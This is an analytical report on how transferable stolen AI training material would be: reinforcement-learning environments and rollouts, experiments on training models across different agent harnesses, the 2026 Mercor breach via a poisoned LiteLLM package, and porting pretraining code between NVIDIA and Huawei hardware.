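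These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes unanimous groups more common, so the true shares are higher. Even so, a thief starting from the plain model could probably learn from many of the coding tasks, but would waste much of its effort on the cybersecurity ones. Larger groups of 16 attempts per task, as in Xiaomi's main run, would reduce the wasted share for cybersecurity to about 39%, though each group would take twice as much compute.

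The thief would still have a weaker model than Xiaomi's if reinforcement learning added only about as much as it did for Xiaomi. Adding 8.3 points to the plain model's 19.5 on MiMo Code Bench (mini) gives 27.8, less than half of Xiaomi's 59.9. The gain could be larger, because the plain model has more left to learn, or smaller, because it succeeds less often.

For this kind of thief, a strong model's recorded rollouts could be more valuable than the tasks. Old rollouts can't replace fresh ones in reinforcement learning, but they are the training data that distillation requires. If an owner stores successful rollouts next to its environments, a thief can take the material for both distillation and reinforcement learning at once. It would make sense to store them separately and guard the rollouts at least as closely as the environments.

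A rival with a strong model of its own needs the demonstrations much less. It can run that model on the stolen tasks and train smaller models on the attempts that pass. It can also skip distillation and start reinforcement learning at once. The closest figures for that case come from Xiaomi's own large models, which had already learned from examples before reinforcement learning. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller one's from 48.7 to 65.7. The smaller model's run cost about $0.9 million. Xiaomi used its full internal suite with all the graders, on models it had prepared for that suite, so a rival with a stolen copy should probably expect somewhat smaller gains.

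## Models trained through one harness and tested in another

Xiaomi's experiment kept the same tasks but changed the base model. A rival with a stolen suite would probably change the harness too. Some of what a model learns from a task may be how to use the owner's tools, which would be of little use in a different harness.

A rival that runs the stolen tasks through its own harness trains its model in the harness it will later use. If the rival instead copies the owner's harness along with the tasks, or trains on the owner's recorded rollouts, the model's skill has to transfer to a different harness. Several experiments from autumn 2026 measured how well skills transfer this way.

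### Knowing the task and working the interface

*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that a benchmark score mixes together. Task competence is the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a problem. Interface competence is the ability to carry out the solution through a particular harness. A model that identifies the right patient record to look up, but writes the request in a format the harness can't read, has task competence but lacks interface competence.

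Lee and colleagues ran the same tasks, containers and verifiers through several harnesses with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On MedAgentBench, where the model reads and updates simulated patient records, the untrained model succeeded in 36% of attempts through the benchmark's own harness. The success rate was 24% with native tool calls, the format the model's developers built in, and 4% with Terminus-2, where the model has to write terminal commands in JSON. With a fourth harness, which uses XML tags and which they kept out of training, the success rate was about 49%.

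The harnesses also differ in which tasks the model can solve at all. With four attempts per task, it solved 38 of the 61 medical tasks through the benchmark's own harness. It solved eight others only through native calls or Terminus-2.

Gaps this large change how much a model can learn from a task. If all tasks were equally hard, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that all eight attempts in a group would pass or all would fail in about 3% of groups at a success rate of 36%, compared with about 72% at 4%. A rival that moved a suite to a harness its model handled badly would waste most of its early training, even if every task ran and every verifier worked. It also couldn't check its port against the owner's logged pass rates, because changing the harness can shift pass rates even if the port is correct.

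### What imitation does to the other harnesses

To see how training affects the two abilities, Lee and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solve the training tasks. They kept its successful rollouts and trained the 4B model to reproduce them. The table shows success rates on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where the model handles a series of user requests by calling functions. The four harnesses have the same functions and verifier, and differ only in the system prompt and the format of calls and results.

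| Rollouts the model imitated | Native calls | JSON | Python-style calls | XML (never trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 33.5 | 28.2 | 20.6 |
| Native calls | 53.8 | 0.1 | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| JSON | 23.4 | 47.7 | 30.7 | 15.8 |
| Python-style calls | 31.5 | 33.8 | 47.7 | 17.8 |
| All three | 60.2 | 50.2 | 49.1 | 20.5 |

Training the model to imitate native calls raised its native score by nine points but reduced its JSON score to almost zero. Training it to imitate all three formats prevented that drop and gave the best result in each format, but in the XML harness it only kept the score at its starting level.

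A score of 0.1% could mean that the model had forgotten the tasks or that it could no longer write JSON calls. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues invented harness rehearsal, in which the instruction spells out the steps. One example tells the model to list a folder and then create a file named after the first entry. There is almost nothing to work out, so the model practises only the interface. They then measured success with native calls after different kinds of training:

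- no training: 44.6%
- demonstrations of the real tasks in JSON and Python-style formats: 8.5%
- rehearsal with native calls: 32.5%
- both: 58.8%

Either kind of training alone lowered the model's score, one by 36.1 points and the other by 12.1, but the two together raised it to 14.2 points above the untrained model's. The demonstrations had evidently taught the model how to do the tasks, but it couldn't use that knowledge until it had practised native calls.

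The failed attempts support this reading. In the lowest-scoring runs, about 40% of the model's turns contained a call written as ordinary text, in JSON or Python-style format, where the harness expected a native call. Adding rehearsal cut this to about 1%. Rehearsal in the wrong format didn't help. In one comparison, the model scored 23.6% with demonstrations alone, 13.5% with JSON rehearsal added, and 57.5% with native rehearsal added.

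The 8.5% for demonstrations alone is at the low end of four training runs, which averaged 12.8% because one run reached 26%. Combining demonstrations with rehearsal averaged 56.8%. On MedAgentBench with Terminus-2 as the target, the main run scored 2.0% with demonstrations, 9.5% with rehearsal and 34.4% with both. Adding demonstrations did not help when native calls were the target on the same benchmark, where rehearsal alone scored 39.6% and the combination scored 36.6%.

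### Why reinforcement learning does less damage

Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model through Terminus-2 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. On the easier puzzles, imitation raised the model's score in Terminus-2 from about 19% to 52.9%, but cut its score in Aider, a coding harness not used in training, from 20.8% to 2.4%. Reinforcement learning raised its Terminus-2 score to 41.1% and left its Aider score at 22.0%.

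The difference probably comes from what each method rewards. Imitation raises the probability of every token in another model's rollout, and Lee and colleagues applied it even to the harness's replies. Those rollouts repeat one way of writing a call, so the model can learn to write calls that way even when the system prompt specifies another.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and here every attempt in a group goes through the same harness. If all eight attempts in the earlier group, three of which passed, open their first tool call with the same tokens, those tokens receive +0.625 three times and −0.375 five times, which adds up to zero. Training changes the choices that separate passing attempts from failing ones, and these don't include a format that every attempt shares. If some attempts fail because of a malformed call, training does correct the format.

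Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their reinforcement learning runs used a learning rate one-tenth that of their imitation runs, which would limit side effects anyway. They also left out the function-calling benchmark, where imitation did the most damage.

Training through one harness can also leave a model no worse in another without making it much better. On MedAgentBench, reinforcement learning through the benchmark's own harness raised the untrained model's score there from 36.1% to 59.8%. The XML score rose by seven points, but the scores with native calls and Terminus-2 changed by no more than a point. More carried over when the model had first imitated rollouts from all three training harnesses. Reinforcement learning through Terminus-2 alone then raised the native-call score from 56.4% to 66.9%. A model seems to need some command of an interface before skill gained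 through another improves its score there. A well-funded rival's model would normally have that command of its own harness.

### Training through several harnesses

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-8B on saved attempts at 183 SWE-Gym tasks, collected through four coding harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They tested the model on SWE-bench Verified in those four harnesses and in a fifth, very simple one not used in training.

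The researchers computed advantages in two ways. One compared attempts only within the same harness, and the other pooled the attempts from all four. Suppose every attempt at a task passes in OpenHands and every attempt fails in Aider. Under the first method, all of these attempts have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. The second method pushes the model towards what it did in OpenHands, which may include habits that only work there. In the experiment, 55.1% of the attempts had an advantage of zero under the first method.

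Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate in the four training harnesses by 0.48 percentage points with the first method and 0.77 with the second, compared with supervised training alone. In the fifth harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 percentage points, neither statistically significant. The choice of harness affected the success rate far more than reinforcement learning did. Averaged over all versions of the model, the success rate was 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands.

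This is weak evidence that skill fails to carry over, because the model had gained hardly any skill. Even the larger gain in the training harnesses may have been zero, since its 99% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to +1.75 points.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the harness systematically in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* and found much larger effects. They divided a harness into five parts: system prompt, tool interface, observation format, context management and workflow. Three versions of each part gave 3^5 = 243 possible harnesses. They chose 18 for training, so that each version of one part appeared with each version of every other part in exactly two of the 18.

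They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on general office-style tasks for 300 steps, with the model making new attempts throughout. They then tested the models in Claude Code, which was outside the set of 243. Averaged over three benchmarks, the scores were:

| Training | 4B model in Claude Code | 30B model in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 32.0 |
| RL through one harness | 28.6 | 35.4 |
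| RL through 18 harnesses | 37.2 | 41.2 |

Training through more harnesses barely lowered the model's score in the original harness. On one benchmark, the 30B model trained through a single harness scored 59.8% in that harness and 48.1% across 18 unseen combinations. The version trained through 18 harnesses scored 59.6% in the original harness and 58.6% across the unseen combinations. For the 4B model, most of the gain on unseen combinations came from going from one harness to three, and training on all 243 did worse than training on 18 with the same budget.

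Training through more harnesses did not always help a smaller model. In *HarnessBandit*, Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,000 tasks through six harnesses, including Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They tested transfer on ClawEval, a benchmark with new tasks and its own harness. The untrained model averaged 0.534. Mixing all six harnesses in each training batch lowered this to 0.510, and mixing only OpenClaw and Codex lowered it to 0.490.

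HarnessBandit is a scheduler that picks one harness for each training step. It favours a harness if attempts in it earn different rewards, which gives the model something to learn from, and if its updates point in a similar direction to those from the other harnesses. The model trained with this scheduler scored 0.556 on ClawEval. Wei and colleagues report one training run per method, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The scheduler used the harnesses fairly evenly, between 21 and 32 times each, so some of the benefit may come from keeping each batch to a single harness rather than from how the scheduler chooses. They could have checked this by rotating through the six harnesses.

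Xiaomi trained on coding tasks through four small harnesses of its own. It avoided training through production harnesses such as Codex because they give the model many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, and because their parts are hard to vary separately. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the average DeepSWE score in three harnesses not used in training (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent) rose from about 50% to 66%.

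Xiaomi repeated the experiment with its small Qwen-based model, starting after distillation. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, reinforcement learning added about 4.6 points in the four training harnesses and 2.8 in the three held-out ones, so about three fifths of the gain carried over. All nine held-out scores went up. But Codex and Claude Code are widely used, and earlier training may have exposed both models to their formats.

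### Why the results disagree

The table compares the results in harnesses that the models had not used in reinforcement learning.

| Study | Model | Training harnesses | Attempts | Change in unseen harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4B | 1 | New | 50.1% to 57.2% in the XML harness |
| Le and colleagues | 8B | 4 | Saved | −0.03 and +0.13 points |
| Bai and colleagues | 4B, 30B | 18 | New | +12.7 and +9.2 points |
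| Wei and colleagues, mixed batches | 2B | 2 or 6 | New | 0.534 to 0.490 or 0.510 |
| Wei and colleagues, scheduler | 2B | 6 | New | 0.534 to 0.556 |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, main experiment | MiMo | 4 | New | About 50% to 66% |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, small model | 9B | 4 | New | +2.8 points |

How often a model succeeds at the start probably matters more than its size. Le and colleagues' model initially solved around 6% of its test tasks, whereas Xiaomi's solved about 50%. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 8B model gained nothing in an unseen harness, while Bai and colleagues' 4B model gained more than their 30B one.

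Le and colleagues and Xiaomi both used four harnesses, so the number of harnesses doesn't distinguish the two coding studies either. The number matters more in the other experiments. Wei and colleagues' two-harness mixture is the clearest case of reinforcement learning tying a model to its harnesses. The score rose from 0.330 to 0.493 on a benchmark that runs in OpenClaw but fell in ClawEval's unfamiliar harness. A very small model trained through two harnesses can apparently learn habits that hurt its performance in others.

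The use of saved attempts more plausibly explains the null result in coding. As the weights change, saved attempts increasingly differ from what the model would now do, so the model gets no feedback on its new behaviour. Le and colleagues refreshed the attempts once, halfway through training, which changed the held-out score by 0.13 points (95% interval −0.85 to +1.10). This does not show what continual refreshing would do. The tasks may also have held the model back, since the earlier audit of SWE-Gym found many tests that reject correct fixes.

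None of these studies varied model size, number of harnesses and freshness of the attempts together, so any explanation is partly guesswork. But a rival lab would resemble Xiaomi more than Le and colleagues, because it would have a capable model, would generate fresh attempts and could use several harnesses.

### What a rival could reuse

A rival that reruns stolen tasks through its own harness avoids most of the transfer problem. The experiments show that this is practical for many public tasks. Wei and colleagues paired each of their 2,000 tasks with six harnesses, and Le and colleagues used the same hidden tests to score patches from five harnesses. This works because the verifier inspects what the model leaves behind, such as a changed repository or a file with an answer, regardless of which program passed the messages.

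Xiaomi, like the KwaiKAT Team, varies the harness during training so that its models don't become dependent on one interface. This gives labs a reason to keep tasks separate from harnesses, which also makes a task suite easier for someone else to use.

Stolen rollouts carry over less reliably, since the rival's model would learn from them by imitation. In the worst case, it would pick up the owner's call format and get worse in the rival's harness. But when Bai and colleagues trained models to imitate rollouts from OpenClaw and tested them in Claude Code, the average score rose from 24.5% to 35.1% for the 4B model and from 32.0% to 38.1% for the 30B model. That was slightly better than reinforcement learning through OpenClaw, which gave 33.4% and 36.3%. They don't explain why imitation worked here, but the two harnesses may be more alike than the formats that Lee and colleagues compared.

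Even when imitation does cause a collapse, repairing it takes little extra data. Lee and colleagues added 186 XML rehearsal rollouts to a training set of 1,395 demonstrations in other formats. The XML score rose from 19.9% to 36.6%, and the other three scores changed by at most 1.2 points. An owner therefore shouldn't count on an unusual tool format to protect its rollouts, though the format may slow a rival down.

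Tasks that depend on a particular harness are harder to reuse. A task might require the model to delegate work to subagents or retrieve notes from the harness's memory system. Its verifier might read the harness's log to check which tools the model called. Lee and colleagues excluded tasks that rely on special tools or external memory, so their results provide little evidence about these cases. A rival would have to copy or rebuild the relevant parts of the harness, and would then be training its model to use features that its own product may not have.

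## Environments built by vendors and the 2026 Mercor breach

Environments that are sold, like those that are stolen, have to work in a training stack that their developer doesn't control. A vendor can't assume that the customer has a particular harness, judge model or sandbox service. Vendor deliveries are therefore the closest lawful parallel to the transfer of a stolen suite. Mercor, one of these vendors, suffered a theft in March 2026.

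### What a lab receives

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer AI labs and frontier labs for a newsletter published by the research group Epoch AI. They found that vendors often deliver an environment as a Docker container, but some products don't need one. The environments on Prime Intellect's public hub use its lighter Verifiers library, and most math problems need only a question and a way to check the answer.

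Demand is growing for environments that teach office work, and vendors build many of these around clones of commercial software. Barber and Denain cite clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. One clone can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one, since setting up another repository takes little work. A thief who copied a good clone could write new tasks for it as well as use the old ones.

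Mercor recruits experts such as lawyers and doctors to produce training data. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. A world consists of all the messages, slides, spreadsheets and other files that a real project would have. The apps are clones of products such as Salesforce and Microsoft 365. A task is a prompt with a verifier, which can be a set of unit tests or a rubric.

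Lawyers from top firms wrote the scenario for one legal environment that Mercor has published. They based it on a real project and outlined the documents it would involve. Models helped write the documents, and Mercor loaded them into a clone of Google Workspace. In one task, the model must compare two companies' maximum liability under a petroleum law.

Foody says models can operate the apps through MCP, a command line or the screen. If every app offers all three, a buyer can use whichever one its harness already supports.

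Karotte's developers say they used the framework, which was opened in October 2026, for frontier labs. If so, products in one format have already gone to more than one private stack, but the claim doesn't show how much each lab had to change.

After delivery, the buyer still has to connect the environment to its trainer, run the sandboxes and choose a judge model for any rubrics. Public accounts don't cover how long this takes, but vendors seem to know little about this stage. When Barber and Denain asked how customers used one company's environments, its founder found it hard to say how much was reinforcement learning and how much was producing examples for imitation. Customers this secretive probably do much of the integration themselves. Unlike a thief, they can still ask the vendor for help when a verifier breaks.

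Another founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation, because large reinforcement learning pipelines are hard to build. A weaker rival might use a stolen environment mainly to produce good examples for its model to imitate. The environment would still have to run and score attempts correctly, but the rival could do without a system like Miles that records the probability of every token.

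### One product, several labs

Vendors sell some environments to a single lab and others to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The higher price has to make up for lost sales to other labs, which suggests that vendors could otherwise sell a typical environment to four or five labs. They would be unlikely to expect that many sales if they had to rewrite the environment for each lab. However, part of the higher price may pay for secrecy or for fitting the environment to the buyer, so vendors may expect fewer customers than the ratio suggests.

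Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly newer labs. He was speaking to potential buyers, and some of his figures need care. He said that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month and gave $2,000 as an example price per task, which would imply $100 million a month from one customer. Sequoia's host said Mercor's total revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, so either very few labs buy on that scale or most tasks cost much less. But his claim that several labs buy the same product agrees with what Barber and Denain heard from other vendors.

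Custom environments probably transfer less well between training stacks. Mercor makes them with separate teams that each work for only one customer. It tests a verifier by having the model it wants to improve attempt a task ten times. People and checking agents then check whether the scores match the quality of the work. This catches errors that those attempts expose, but a rival's model might solve the task in a way that the rubric's author never considered, and the rubric could then score it wrongly.

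Vendors can also match task difficulty to the customer's model. Foody's ideal is a task that the model usually fails but solves once or twice in 16 attempts. Bay and Yearick's formula implies that, at those success rates, the model would learn nothing from between 12% and 36% of groups of 16 attempts. For a rival whose model succeeds only 1% of the time, the figure is 85%. The rival could set such tasks aside and return to them once its model had improved. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some tasks with a 0% success rate, because they become learnable later in training.

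Mercor has also used its tasks to train a model from another company. According to Foody, training GLM 4.7, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. He said the gains also carried over to other benchmarks. If this is right, the tasks pass the third test of portability with a base model that Mercor did not build. But Foody didn't say whether the 26.6% score came from tasks the model had trained on, and Mercor was testing its own product.

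### How much a thief would save

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A thief avoids this cost but still has to pay for training. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing per task. Mercor's GLM run cost about $278 per task ($500,000 / 1,800). The table shows the purchase price as a share of the total cost of buying a task and training on it.

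| Computing cost per task | $200 task | $2,000 task |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 (Mechanize's estimate) | 8% | 45% |
| $278 (Mercor's run) | 42% | 88% |

Theft therefore saves the most when the tasks are expensive and the rival uses little computing on each. These figures leave out the time saved, which could be worth more than the money to a rival trying to catch up. They also leave out the cost of bad tasks. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many website clones are too buggy to be useful. A lab can stop buying from a careless vendor, but a thief might spend $2,400 of computing on a task before finding it worthless.

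### From a poisoned library to a 4 TB claim

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's release system ran a security scanner, Trivy, without specifying a version. Attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's own account, from its chief executive and chief technology officer. The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, and a second soon followed. Both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the public index of Python packages, quarantined them.

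Some accounts give the date as 27 March, including The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and the anonymous *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*. That date must be wrong, because LiteLLM had already frozen new releases on 25 March, according to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026). The error may come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an incident notice last updated on 27 March.

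Mercor used LiteLLM. The company told its experts in a letter of 25 June, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the malware had given an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data.

On 30 March, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 TB from Mercor (Kannegieter, *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*). The group said it had 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents (Hartman). Smalley describes a smaller claim of hundreds of gigabytes in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Mercor soon confirmed the incident, calling itself one of thousands of affected companies. It did not respond to specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

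The size of the claimed theft is no reason to doubt the official explanation. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* doubts that 40 minutes was long enough to steal so much and suggests that the intruders may have got in some other way, but 40 minutes was only the period in which someone could install the malicious package. By Mercor's dates, the intruders then had about six days, and copying 4 TB at 1 gigabit per second takes about nine hours.

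On 4 April, The Next Web reported, citing Wired, that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects. Kannegieter adds that the stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million on a non-exclusive basis, so several parties could buy it.

Other companies were also at risk. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK and names Nvidia, AWS and Salesforce among those potentially affected. All three build training software or environments, but the estimate covers possible exposure, not confirmed theft. LiteLLM was attacked again in October 2026, separately from the March breach. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the October attack to a key that the company had exposed by mistake in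 May.

### What the thieves are known to have taken

Mercor has confirmed that an intruder downloaded data, including personal information about its experts. Its letter notifying people about their own personal data doesn't mention environments or customers' material, but Mercor would have had little reason to mention them there, so the omission isn't evidence either way about whether they were taken.

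According to the attackers, 72% of the stolen material was video and identity documents, 23% was source code, and 5% was the user database. Video and identity documents are of little use for reinforcement learning. But these shares are a poor guide to value, because prompts and rubrics are mostly text, and thousands of them would take up little space.

Lapsus$ also published samples. Nolan, citing TechCrunch, says they included what appeared to be Slack messages, internal ticketing information and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nolan also cites "unconfirmed reports circulating online" that thieves took customers' datasets.

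*Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* makes much larger claims about the training data, but its author had seen only two small sample files and none of the source code, stored files or Slack messages. The analysis mentions a project that built reinforcement learning environments, which is different from having the environments.

None of these reports shows that the thieves took a runnable environment. They could have, since Mercor has to store its products somewhere and 939 GB of source code may include many app clones and verifiers. But the code could also be mostly the software Mercor uses to interview and pay its experts.

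Some commentators go well beyond this evidence. The Next Web suggests that the hackers may have obtained the "blueprints" for leading models. The security company Halborn states as fact that the attacker took detailed records of how Meta "builds reinforcement learning", but gives no source. Kannegieter argues that fast-following labs, especially in China, will surely try to get the data, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much annotated data or information about labs' methods leaked.

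Meta's pause shows that a large customer was worried, but not what Meta had lost. Meta had not commented publicly, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. A company would reasonably pause work with a supplier while still trying to find out what had leaked.

### Whether rivals could have gained a lab's training capability

The usefulness of the stolen data depends on which kinds of material it contained. The table applies the three portability tests to each kind, assuming the thieves took it.

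| Material | Evidence of theft | Would it run? | Would it score attempts as before? | Could it improve a rival's model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Attackers' claim | Only any app clones, tools and verifiers in it | Yes, if it includes the verifiers and their settings | Yes, if the tasks came with it |
| Task data: prompts, files and rubrics | Unconfirmed reports | After the rival supplies a sandbox and tools | Nearly, for exact answers; for rubrics, it depends on the judge | Yes, probably more than the other material |
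| Project documents | Unconfirmed reports | No | No, but they may explain the intended scoring | Indirectly, by helping the rival write new tasks |
| Messages | Samples that appeared to contain them | No | No, but they may mention known faults | Indirectly, and probably very little |

Task data could be valuable even without the rest of the environment. Suppose a rival had the documents, prompt and rubric for a legal task like the one Foody described, but not the clone of Google Workspace. It could put the documents in an ordinary folder and give its model tools for searching and reading files. The model would still practise the legal reasoning, but it would not learn to find a message in an email program or a figure in an online spreadsheet. The rival would also need its own judge model, but Xiaomi's case suggests this is manageable for most knowledge work.

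If the thieves took many complete tasks, a rival could have gained a useful training set. That is much less than a lab's training capability, which also includes a strong base model, a working training stack, a lot of computing power, the environments the lab built itself, and experience in choosing what to train on. Mercor never had most of these, so the thieves could not have taken them from it.

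The Next Web goes further, arguing that a training methodology is harder to copy than a dataset and that Mercor's files may have revealed its customers' methods. Project documents could show what a lab was buying and how it wanted experts to grade the work. But if vendors often don't know whether customers use their products for reinforcement learning or for imitation, their files are unlikely to show how a lab combines thousands of tasks in a training run. Barber and Denain say labs build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, so labs have probably kept some of their most revealing work away from vendors.

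Some of the material may have been available anyway, since Mercor has published some of its environments and sells others to several labs. Stealing a non-exclusive dataset mainly saves a rival the purchase price, unless Mercor would have refused to sell to that rival. The loss of exclusive custom work is more serious because the customer paid to keep others from having it.

The data's value is unclear from the reported asking price of $1 million. Kannegieter considers that a bargain, since Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day. The same money would lawfully buy 500 to 5,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, with support from the vendor. The price may have been low because the data contained little of use for training, because the seller hoped to sell many copies, or because buyers couldn't check what they were getting.

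Mercor's customers as a whole kept buying after the breach. Kannegieter cites a report that Mercor's annual revenue rate had recently reached $1 billion when the breach happened, and Sequoia's host said that it had since grown to about $2 billion. Labs would probably have cut back if they had believed that everything they bought from Mercor would reach their rivals. But they may have had few other suppliers that could work on the same scale, so the revenue growth is only weak evidence that the damage was small.

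### Why vendor-built suites are probably easier to move

A thief who steals a vendor's finished environment benefits from the work the vendor did to make it usable by customers. An in-house verifier can depend on the lab's own judge models and cluster settings, but a vendor has to remove such dependencies, or tell the customer about them, before its product will work elsewhere. A vendor that sells the same suite to several labs also has a reason to use common formats, write clear instructions and fix anything that confused the first buyer. Vendors tend to use clones instead of live websites and accounts, and the clones can be copied as files.

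A vendor's copy can also be less useful than the lab's. The lab may have repaired faulty tasks after delivery, removed those that were too easy for its model, or added defences against reward hacking, and the vendor might never see those changes. But some vendors may run an app on their own servers and give the lab only a connection to it. Someone who stole the lab's files would then have only the client program, while someone who broke into the vendor could take the app as well.

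The claim that vendor-built environments are easier to port rests mostly on how vendors do business, since nobody has published a direct comparison of vendor-built and in-house suites. The claim would be wrong if most large contracts required environments in the customer's private format, with calls to the customer's own tools, because those would be tied to one stack just as in-house environments are. It would also be wrong if a second lab usually needed as much engineering time to install a vendor's suite as to install another lab's internal one.

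Two labs that had bought the same suite could test its portability by running the reference solutions in both stacks, then scoring the same saved attempts in each and comparing the verdicts. If many verdicts differed, vendor-built environments would be less portable than their sales suggest. The labs could also compare how much each model improved, but the result would mean little unless the models started at a similar level.

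## Moving pretraining code to different hardware

Pretraining code depends on particular chips in a way most environments don't. Speed also matters far more for pretraining code, because a port that produces exactly the right results can still be nearly useless if training takes three times as long.

The usual measure of speed is utilisation, which is the arithmetic the model needs as a share of the chips' peak capacity. Even tuned runs leave most of that capacity unused. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% utilisation for pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 chips after optimisation.

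### What ties the code to a cluster

Kernels are small programs that each carry out one kind of calculation on the chip. Researchers write most model code in PyTorch, a library that chooses the kernels for them. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that on Huawei's Ascend chips, an add-on called torch_npu passes PyTorch's operations to Huawei's own kernels, and that a separate Huawei library sends messages between chips. Ordinary PyTorch code can therefore run on Ascend with few changes, but kernels that labs wrote by hand to gain speed on NVIDIA chips can't.

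Numerical formats can tie code to a single generation of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, half the memory of the common 16-bit format. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains that NVIDIA's Hopper chips lose precision when they add up FP8 products. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and did the additions at higher precision, which kept the loss of accuracy below 0.25% in trials on smaller models. The scaling slowed the calculation because partial results had to move between two parts of the chip. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips support block scaling in hardware, so anyone moving this code to them would want to replace some of its most carefully tuned parts.

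Long runs also fail and have to restart, so the code regularly saves a checkpoint containing the weights and the optimizer's running averages. For a model with 718 billion parameters, a checkpoint takes about 8.6 TB, at 12 bytes per parameter (a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit averages). This data is spread across the chips according to how the run divides the model. The programs that save it, detect failed machines and bring in spares depend on the lab's storage and scheduler. In Beam's pretraining, slow warm-up after restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%. A data loader tuned for the owner's storage could also deliver batches too slowly on a rival's system, leaving chips idle.

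### One model shape, two parallelism plans

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take 1.3 TB at two bytes each, while an NVIDIA H800 has 80 GB of memory. Engineers therefore write a parallelism plan, which assigns parts of the model to different chips. There are several ways to do this, and large runs combine them:

- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers.
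- Expert parallelism puts a layer's experts on different chips, and each token travels to the chips that hold its experts.
- Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices among chips, which then have to exchange results within every layer.

DeepSeek and Huawei wrote plans for models of almost the same shape. The table draws on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu Team.

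| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 NVIDIA H800s | About 6,000 Huawei Ascends |
| Parameters | 671 billion | 718 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts per layer (used per token) | 256 (8) | 256 (8) |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 16 |
| Tensor parallelism | None | Across 8 chips |
| Where a layer's experts sit | 64 GPUs in 8 machines | 32 chips in 4 machines |

A rival that moved DeepSeek's training code to Huawei's cluster might want to change how it uses tensor parallelism. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. Its links between GPUs in the same machine are slower, at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Tensor parallelism depends on those links, so DeepSeek trained without it. Huawei's simulations favoured using it across all eight chips in a machine.

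The expert traffic also fits different hardware poorly. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts, and if those were on eight different machines, the token would cross the slower network between machines eight times. DeepSeek avoided this by changing the model itself so that the router chooses experts from at most four machines. Each token then crosses the network at most four times, and the faster links inside each machine carry it to the right GPUs.

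This restriction would have no effect on Huawei's layout, because the experts are spread over only four machines. Huawei copies every token to the other three machines, and each machine then passes it to the chips that need it. On DeepSeek's eight machines, the same method would copy every token to seven others. The rival would also have to rewrite the programs that move DeepSeek's tokens, since they run on up to 20 of the H800's processing units and forward data over NVIDIA's own links.

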